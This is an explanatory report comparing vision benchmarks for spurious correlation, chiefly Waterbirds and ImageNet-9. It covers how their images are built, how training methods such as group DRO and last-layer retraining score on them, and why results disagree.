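# Benchmarks for spurious correlation in vision models: Waterbirds, ImageNet-9, ObjectNet and Salient ImageNet, and why they disagree

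## What a spurious correlation is and how a benchmark can measure reliance on it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow". In image classification, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and something that tends to appear near the labelled object but isn't part of it. Photographs of cows mostly show pastures, for example, so green grass predicts the label "cow" fairly well. A classifier that learns this link in training can fail on a cow that stands somewhere else. Since about 2019, researchers have built several benchmarks, which are sets of images with a fixed way of scoring, to measure how heavily classifiers rely on such links. Four of them, Waterbirds, ImageNet-9, ObjectNet and Salient ImageNet, measure this reliance in different ways, and a model or training method that does well on one sometimes does badly on another.

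In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal.

The cow's muzzle, horns and hide are core features because they are part of the object named by the label. The grass is a spurious feature because it tends to appear with the object in the data but is not part of it. These definitions follow *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. In an example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), a mountain is spurious for the class "Alpine ibex" and core for "volcano".

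Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine learning literature and found very few papers that used this definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. Defining spurious features as things outside the object is closest to the test of relevance. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the test of new data, defining a correlation as spurious if nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. A background can be spurious by the first test but not the second. If a farm's camera only films cows on grass, the grass is outside the cow, but relying on it will never cause an error there.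 So a benchmark can accurately measure reliance on backgrounds without showing that the reliance does any harm in a given use.

### Why ordinary training picks up both kinds of feature

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error over all training examples as small as possible. The technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. For n images x with labels y, and a model f, ERM looks for the parameters that minimize

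(1/n) · Σ loss(f(x), y),

where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in this formula says which part of the picture a prediction should come from. If most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, the rule "green means cow" already gets most of the pictures right. The animal's shape settles many of the rest. And where the animal is small, blurred or half hidden, the grass fills in for it. The lowest average error therefore usually comes from using both.

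Arjovsky and colleagues work through a small case in which the spurious variable gets nearly all the weight. Let Y be the quantity to predict. X₁ is a cause of Y, with Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ². X₂ is an after-effect of Y, with X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. The least-squares prediction of Y from both variables is

Ŷ = X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ² X₂ / (σ² + 1).

With σ² = 10, X₁ gets a weight of about 0.09 and X₂ about 0.91, because X₂ is a less noisy predictor of Y. The average squared error is then about 0.9, against 10 for a rule that uses X₁ alone, so ERM favors the mixture. But if something changes X₂ without changing Y, as moving a cow to a beach changes the background but not the cow, the mixture's error can grow without limit, while the error of the rule that uses X₁ alone stays the same.

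A model's reliance on a spurious feature should grow with the share of training examples in which that feature matches the label, and with how informative the feature is compared with the core features, according to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). Neural networks also tend to favour simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as an animal's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "simplicity bias".

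Relying on spurious features is not a malfunction, and sometimes it is the right thing for a model to do. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) points out that when core features are noisy, even the best possible model needs the spurious ones to reach its highest accuracy. Singla and Feizi's later paper with Moayeri gives the example of the class "matchstick", where a bright flame can hide the match completely. The flame is spurious by definition, but it is good evidence that a match is there.

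### Datasets, models and groups

Much of this research starts from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with roughly 1,300 training images per class. Accuracy on ImageNet's test images is the standard measure of image recognition. Those images resemble the training images, including their backgrounds, so spurious features help on both. Relying on them becomes a problem under a distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data.

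Researchers usually pretrain a model on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the smaller task they care about. The two dominant families of model are convolutional networks and vision transformers. Convolutional networks use small filters that each respond to a local area of the image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use attention, a mechanism that combines information from all the patches at once, so they start with a weaker built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that vision transformers are competitive after pretraining on large amounts of data.

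*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. To classify a photograph, a user computes its similarity to "a photo of a cow", "a photo of a camel" and so on, and takes the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on the task. In the paper's tests, zero-shot CLIP models were much more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

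To see where a model fails, researchers divide the images into groups that each share one class and one value of the spurious feature. The cow and camel problem has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and it can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network with ERM to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The network's average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. A model could get every picture in a group of that size wrong and lose less than one point of average accuracy.

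Newer and larger models still rely on spurious correlations, and their ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring that reliance directly. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (a rank correlation of 0.68). The correlation was only 0.27 on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which both the background and a second object can mislead the model. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

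### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A benchmark can show a model objects in unusual surroundings and measure how far its accuracy falls, but a fall has several possible causes. The model may rely on the usual background. It may be bad at recognizing the object itself, a weakness that familiar surroundings had masked. Or the new pictures may be harder for reasons unrelated to the background, such as dim light, an odd angle or the ragged edge of a pasted cut-out.

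A serious worry is that accuracy can fall simply because a benchmark's images are harder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new ImageNet test set, for which the researchers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could and did not intend to change the backgrounds. Accuracy still fell, and the paper's explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. A test set can also be easier in some ways and harder in others. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues call their photographs easier than ImageNet's because the objects are mostly centred and in full view, but harder because the surroundings and angles are unusual.

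In their main experiment, Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and tested it at the same locations and at new ones. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animals, which removes most of the background, and trained and tested again, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11, which suggests that the background was much of the problem. But the relative increase in error at new locations grew from 115% to 140%. Cropping also makes the animal fill more of the frame, so it probably made recognition easier everywhere. The experiment shows that the classifier did much worse in new places, but it is harder to say how much of that was due to reliance on the background.

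*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a statistical method for dividing a fall in accuracy into the part due to a larger share of hard but familiar examples, the part due to a changed relation between features and outcomes, and the part due to examples that were rare or absent in training. This reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because a cow on a beach both breaks the usual relation between background and label and is rare in the training data.

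Editing the picture makes the results harder to interpret. Singla and Feizi considered painting suspect regions black but decided against it because ImageNet models have not been trained on photographs with black regions. A drop in accuracy might therefore come mostly from the unfamiliar black regions rather than the missing feature.

Even with a perfectly clean measurement, the ranking of two models can depend on whether we compare their accuracy or how much it drops when backgrounds are misleading. Suppose model A labels 95% of pictures correctly when the backgrounds are the usual ones and 75% when they are misleading, while model B scores 80% and 70%. B has the smaller drop, 10 points against A's 20, but A is more accurate on both sets. On any mix of the two, A leads by 5 to 15 points, so it is the better choice for classifying such pictures, even though B's accuracy changes less with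 the background. "More robust" could describe either model, so the phrase is not much use until someone defines it.

The gap does not identify the mechanism either, because two different mechanisms could produce the same scores. A may recognize 75% of the objects whatever the background, and a helpful background lets it get another 20% right. Or A may be able to recognize 95% of the objects, but a misleading background overrides the correct answer in 20% of the pictures. Better recognition would shrink the gap in the first case, where the background compensates for weak recognition, while in the second case recognition is already good and the background interferes with it.

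Real models show the same pattern as A and B, on a smaller scale. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pasted objects onto new backgrounds and tested five models pretrained on ImageNet. The model with the highest ImageNet accuracy scored 85.4% with backgrounds from the right class and 77.6% with backgrounds from a random class. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, scored 82.3% and 76.3%. The ResNet-50 was less accurate in both conditions, but its accuracy fell by 6.0 points rather than 7.8.

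### The four benchmarks side by side

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods on it. The four benchmarks in this report differ in both dataset and metric.

| Benchmark | Source | What changes | Does the model train on it? | Classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
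| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | The training data: each kind of bird appears mostly on one kind of background | Yes, by fine-tuning | 2 (in 4 groups) | Worst-group accuracy |
| ImageNet-9 | Xiao and colleagues | The background of the test image | Optional: some models come straight from ImageNet, others train on the benchmark's own images | 9 | Background gap: accuracy with a pasted background from the right class, minus accuracy with one from a random class |
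| ObjectNet | Barbu and colleagues | The collection conditions: background, rotation and viewpoint | No, the terms of use forbid it | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | Accuracy of the model's first guess, and of its first five |
| Salient ImageNet | Singla and Feizi; larger version by Singla and colleagues | The pixels in a region, through added noise | Not for the standard test; the larger version also offers training images | 232, later 1,000 | Core accuracy (noise outside the core region) and spurious accuracy (noise inside it); later also relative core sensitivity, which adjusts the difference for general robustness to noise |

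The training column is important for interpreting the scores. A Waterbirds score reflects the training method as much as the model, because the model learned from a dataset in which researchers planted the correlation. An ObjectNet score describes a finished model, with whatever correlations were in its original training data.

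## Waterbirds: a correlation built into the training set

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built it to test their own training method, and they wanted a correlation whose strength they could control. They created one by cutting birds out of some photographs and pasting them onto others.

### How the images are made

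The birds come from CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Every photograph has a species label and a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. The construction has four steps:

1. Sort the species into two classes. Seabirds (gulls, terns, albatrosses, pelicans and so on) and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes become "waterbirds". Every other species becomes a "landbird".
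2. Use the mask to cut each bird out of its photograph.
3. Paste it onto a water scene (an ocean or a natural lake) or a land scene (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest).
4. In the training set, give 95% of the birds in each class the matching background and 5% the other one.

This produces 4,795 training images in four groups of very unequal size:

| | On land | On water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
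| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both give the four counts, but with the landbird and waterbird labels swapped. We know this because Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.

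A rule based only on the background would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and mislabel the other 240.

Unlike the training set, the validation set (images for choosing settings, not for fitting the model) and the test set show half of each class on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. This split was meant to provide enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them reliably. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, however, they weight the four groups by their share of the training set, so the average describes performance on data like the training data.

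### Group DRO and ordinary training

The method that Waterbirds was meant to test is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. ERM minimizes the average loss over all n training images, while group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

ERM: (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over all images

Group DRO: the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n_g images in group g

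Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on birds with matching backgrounds, 1 on landbirds on water and 2 on waterbirds on land. The ERM objective is then about 0.11 and the group DRO objective is 2. Halving the loss on waterbirds on land would lower the ERM objective by about 0.01 and the group DRO objective by 1.

During training, the program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each image's effect on the model by its group's weight. This requires a group label for every training image, but not for the test images.

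Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with both methods. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Training settings | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Stop after one pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
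| Best of a search over settings | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

With standard settings, models trained with either method labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss was then close to zero in every group, which left group DRO almost nothing to correct. The models had fitted the rare images without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. Group DRO was still 17 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe it as no better than ERM under these conditions, which matches their CelebA results but not their Waterbirds results.

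The larger gains came with regularization, which here means anything that stops the model from fitting its training data perfectly. One method is the ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. For Waterbirds, this penalty was 10,000 times stronger than usual. Another method is to stop training early, after one pass through the data instead of 300. A model under either constraint can't get every training image right, and ERM leaves most of the errors in the rare groups because they contribute so little to the average loss. After one pass, ERM's accuracy on its worst group was 7.1% even on the training images. Group DRO can't neglect a group this way, because that group would immediately become the one that sets its objective.

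Small groups also overfit more, so a further change to group DRO adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is chosen on the validation set. With the strong ℓ2 penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### What the design isolates

Researchers control how birds and backgrounds are paired, so they can change the correlation and keep everything else the same. Kirichenko and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had the matching background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4%. Hard outlines around the birds and odd scenes, such as a gull in a bamboo forest, can't explain the decline, because the 50% version has them too. This experiment isolates the effect of the correlation much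 better than a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar places, such as the one with wildlife cameras, where many things change at once.

Waterbirds tests only whether a training method resists a known correlation with one binary feature when the training set has a few counterexamples. Researchers know beforehand what the spurious feature is and which images break the pattern, and group DRO takes this information as input. Someone training a model on ordinary photographs usually knows neither. The land backgrounds are also all forest, so a model could score well without being any better at classifying a gull in a car park.

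### Correlation and class imbalance

Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, so a model could do badly on waterbirds on land partly because it has seen few waterbirds of any kind. That would be a problem of class imbalance, not spurious correlation. Idrissi and colleagues separated the two problems by balancing either the two classes or the four groups. They tried both discarding images until the sizes were equal (subsampling) and drawing images from the smaller sets more often (reweighting).

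| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 |

Balancing the classes did little or nothing, which makes sense because a training set with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds still has 95% of them on matching backgrounds. Balancing the groups removes the correlation and worked about as well as group DRO. So class imbalance does not seem to be the main difficulty in Waterbirds.

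Group subsampling keeps only 56 images per group, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the training set. It still gave the highest score in the table, although the methods that use group labels did not differ significantly on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues took the strong result from so few images as a sign that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the rest of the data. Simple balancing was not enough on MultiNLI, a text dataset where the spurious feature is present in only a small share of the examples. Group DRO beat every balancing method there by more than eight points.

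Which mismatched birds a model trains on can matter as much as how many there are. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing small training subsets, reports a worst-group accuracy of 52.3% for random subsets of Waterbirds. Random subsets with a larger share of mismatched birds reached 63.7%. At those same group sizes, choosing difficult images lowered accuracy to 52.2%, while choosing easy images gave 64.0%.

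### Last-layer retraining

It would be natural to assume that an ERM model with a low Waterbirds score never learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that this is mostly wrong. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which gives each number a weight and adds them up into a score for each class. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only the last layer:

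1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Throw away the last layer and keep the feature extractor as it is.
3. Take a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups, and fit a new last layer to their features by logistic regression.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a model relies less on a background that is usually helpful. Since the feature extractor had not changed, it must already have contained the information needed to recognize the birds.

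A test without backgrounds supports the same conclusion. The researchers placed the birds on plain grey and ran the ERM models on them without retraining. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7% for the model trained on the 95% version of the dataset and 94% for the one trained on the 100% version, which had reached only 38.4% on ordinary Waterbirds images. The researchers also found that a model's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background can outweigh a bird that the model has recognized.

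A low score therefore largely reflects how the last layer weights the features. The model still makes the errors as it stands, but retraining that layer on a small balanced set of images is enough to correct them. Group DRO's advantage over ERM also came from better weights for the features rather than better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured worst-group accuracies of 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both models, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90%.

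DFR takes its balanced images from the validation set, so part of its success may come from better data. The validation set is a random fifth of CUB's original training photographs, or about 1,200 images, with half of the waterbirds on land. It should therefore contain roughly twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, which has 56.

The other reason is pretraining. These networks had already learned from ImageNet, which includes many photographs of birds, so some of the core features credited to ERM may have come from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affects feature quality. They also note that a model can't simply reuse its pretrained features on satellite images and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet. Pretraining is probably not the full explanation, since Kirichenko and colleagues also recovered core features from networks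 trained from scratch on simpler artificial images.

A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a model learned the planted correlation from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on birds against grey backgrounds, so the fine-tuning data contained no link between background and label. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images was 75.2%, barely above the 73.8% of the model trained with the 95% correlation. The unfamiliar backgrounds may have lowered its accuracy, or its ImageNet features may already have associated water with waterbirds.

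### Errors in the images and labels

*MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) identified two faults in the dataset. Some of the Places scenes already contain birds, so an image labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. Some landbirds are also mislabelled as waterbirds because their species names are similar.

A list of 36 "seabirds" compiled for experiments with this data in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) suggests how that happened. It includes the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, all land-dwelling songbirds. All three names contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns may have picked them up. A table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the three as water birds, though it correctly lists the Green-tailed Towhee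 as a land bird. Fine-tuned models can learn these wrong labels from the training set. This puts zero-shot models at a disadvantage, because they don't see those labels and are marked wrong when they classify the birds correctly.

Taghanaki and colleagues removed the images with extra birds and corrected the labels. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, and they attribute the improvement from 60% to the corrections. But they took the 60% from Sagawa and colleagues' published results instead of rerunning ERM on the original images, and Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% without any corrections. It is therefore still unclear how much the errors matter. On the corrected images, group DRO scored 89.3%, still 8.5 points above ERM.

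CUB has errors of its own. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a cleaned version that omits 119 training and 133 test images because the bird belongs to none of CUB's 200 categories. These errors probably matter less for Waterbirds, because mistaking one gull for another doesn't change whether the bird is labeled a waterbird.

### Choosing models with group labels

Model selection probably affects results more than any of these errors. Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This requires group labels, even for methods that don't use them in training. When Idrissi and colleagues instead selected models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy over four datasets dropped by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and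 10.4 for group subsampling. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

Sagawa and colleagues warned that their validation set was unusually convenient because it was less skewed than the training data. In a typical application, the validation set would be just as skewed, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

Tuning also explains much of the variation in ERM's published results on Waterbirds. With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 63.7%, Izmailov and colleagues report 68.8%, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings, report 85.5%. A new method that scores 88% would beat ERM by 28 points or by only 2.5, depending on which of these baselines is used.

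### Whether Waterbirds still separates current models

The best training methods now have similar scores on Waterbirds. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) notes that ResNet-50 is still the usual network for these comparisons. With that network, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% for group DRO and 92.3% for DFR, almost the same as in 2022. Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of group DRO's 91.4% at 1.1 points, so the test set is too small for a 0.7-point difference to mean much. On the two other datasets in the 2026 comparison, MetaShift and NICO++, DFR was ahead by more than five points.

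Waterbirds still separates ordinary training from methods that use group labels, at least when the features are weak. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fitted only a last layer on fixed ResNet-50 features and got 51.0% with ERM and 81.2% with DFR. Their DFR score is almost 12 points below the 2022 score, which they attribute partly to a deliberately simple training setup. This gap is far larger than the one between DFR and group DRO.

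Stronger networks leave less room for improvement on Waterbirds. By 2022, Izmailov and colleagues had reached 97% accuracy on the worst group. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, with plain ERM and then retrained the last layer.

However, newer feature extractors do not remove the problem by themselves. Besides the ResNet-50, Octadion and colleagues used features from CLIP, from a vision transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, and from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They measured coverage, which is how often the model's set of possible labels contains the right one. The target was 90%. In one case the sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group raised ERM's worst-group coverage with all four feature extractors,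 so the groups still differed, though on some models perhaps not by much. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also reports gains on Waterbirds with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, from rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated before fitting the last layer. The rescaling would not have helped if the model had already ignored the background entirely. How heavily a modern model relies on the background probably depends on both the model and how one fits the last layer.

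Some models still score well when Waterbirds is made harder. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains CLIP-type models to produce similar features for a bird regardless of background, then fine-tunes them on Waterbirds. Their worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when bird type and background were 100% correlated in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM model scored 38.4% under the same condition.

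## ImageNet-9: swapping backgrounds at test time

Unlike Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 can test models that have already been trained. Xiao and colleagues changed only the test images, keeping each object and replacing its background.

### How the images are made

The nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each one combines ImageNet classes that share an ancestor in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Dog covers 116 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, fish covers 16, and all nine together cover 370. The classes are broad because the method needs images with a bounding box, a rectangle around the object, and too few ImageNet images have one to build a test for each original class.

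The researchers kept pictures with exactly one bounding box. Because a box doesn't show an object's outline, they found the outline with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. They checked the test cut-outs by hand and removed those that missed the object or kept much of the background, which left 450 test images per class, or 4,050 in all. The training set has 5,045 images per class, which they did not check by hand. Another training set, IN-9L, also uses pictures without boxes and is about four times as big.

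From these pictures they made eight versions of the dataset:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with copies of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
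| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

The three mixed versions take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T. To make an Only-BG-T image, the researchers tile the largest strip of the picture outside the box and cover the object with it. They chose this crude method over a neural network that fills holes realistically because such a network may have learned the same correlations, and might, for example, fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

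### The background gap

The benchmark's main score, the background gap, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would also count the damage done by pasting, since cut-outs have rough edges and sometimes carry traces of the old background. Mixed-Same has the same faults, so they should largely cancel out when we subtract one accuracy from the other. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 19.9 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, but it had already lost 13.9 of them on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the same class as the original.

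Mixed-Same is an imperfect control, however, because "the same class" means one of the nine broad classes. A gull in front of a forest counts as having the right background if the forest comes from a picture of another bird. ImageNet-9 would therefore mostly miss the correlation in Waterbirds. Accuracy may also fall from Original to Mixed-Same partly because models rely on the particular background in the object's original photograph.

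Implausible scenes are also a problem. A fish in front of a street is probably stranger than a fish in front of another fish's background, and comparing accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand does not cancel out this difference. A model might do worse on Mixed-Rand because the scene is unfamiliar, even if it has not linked streets to vehicles.

Testing on black backgrounds roughly separates how much of the gap is help from a matching background and how much is harm from a misleading one. A ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 84.1% with black backgrounds, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. Compared with black, a same-class background raised accuracy by 5.8 points and a random one lowered it by 8.5. But black backgrounds are also unfamiliar to the model. If that lowered its score, the help was smaller than these figures suggest and the harm was larger.

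A newer experiment suggests that backgrounds hurt accuracy more than they help. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut out eight kinds of animal and vehicle and pasted each onto eight kinds of background. For 20 ImageNet classifiers, no background raised average accuracy on any object by more than about one point compared with plain grey. Even sky and clouds slightly lowered accuracy on airplanes, and a building lowered it by 51 points.

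### How much models use backgrounds

Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information about the class. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of the three versions without objects and tested it on the original photographs. The models scored between 42% and 49%, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the hole left by the object, because a model trained only on objects against black still got about 23% on the background-only images. The silhouettes in No-FG reveal even more about the class. A model trained on them reached 71% on No-FG test images, compared with 50% to 54% for the rectangle versions.

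This shows that a model can learn from backgrounds, but not that one trained on whole pictures does. For that, the researchers measured the gap in ten networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on IN-9L. These are the accuracies in percent and the gaps in points:

| Trained on | Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MobileNet-v3 | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
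| ImageNet | EfficientNet-b0 | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet | Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet | DPN-92 | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |
| IN-9L | AlexNet | 86.7 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 |
| IN-9L | ShuffleNet | 95.7 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 |
| IN-9L | ResNet-50 | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| IN-9L | Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 |
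| IN-9L | VGG16-BN | 97.6 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 |

Every network did worse with random backgrounds, by 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 after training on IN-9L.

In the same experiments, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the model answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, since each object was tested on many backgrounds and one failure was enough to count. But some backgrounds mislead the model on many objects. The most effective insect background led a ResNet-50 to answer "insect" for about 52% of the objects that were not insects.

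The other result is that models needed the background for about 35% of the images. An image counts towards this figure if the model classifies the original photograph correctly but misclassifies the same object in Mixed-Rand. This figure doesn't control for the effect of pasting, so 35% is probably too high. The model, a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller Original set, scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the drop from Original to Mixed-Rand was already present in Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds come from the right class.

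These figures all count right and wrong answers, which can hide differences in how models respond. *DECAF* (You, 2026) audited 72 models on ImageNet-9. For each object, it gradually turned a blurred picture into two finished ones with different backgrounds and tracked the difference between the model's scores along the way. Cases with nearly the same total difference could involve quite different behaviour. Sometimes the model switched to the class of the new background. In other cases it scored the two finished pictures almost equally, but blur or noise in the background easily changed its answer. Splitting the total by how it related to the final difference identified a behaviour that was actually present in 96.4% of matched cases, compared with 35.0% for the total alone.

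### The ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet reversal

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50x2, a version with wider layers, after training on ImageNet and after training on IN-9L. ResNet-50 has the smaller gap after ImageNet training (6.0 points against 8.7) but the larger one after IN-9L training (14.3 against 12.6). On Mixed-Rand, ResNet-50 is 3.3 points more accurate than the wider network after ImageNet training and 2.4 points less accurate after IN-9L training.

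So neither architecture is simply more robust to backgrounds. The gap depends on the training data as well, and changing that data can change which network has the smaller gap. The reversal is not certain, though. If we treat the accuracies as independent samples of 4,050 images, the difference between the two gaps is 2.7 points for the ImageNet pair, with a standard error of about 1.3, and 1.7 points for the IN-9L pair, with a standard error of about 1.1. The true errors are probably smaller because all the models were tested on the same objects, but another training run could also shift the results.

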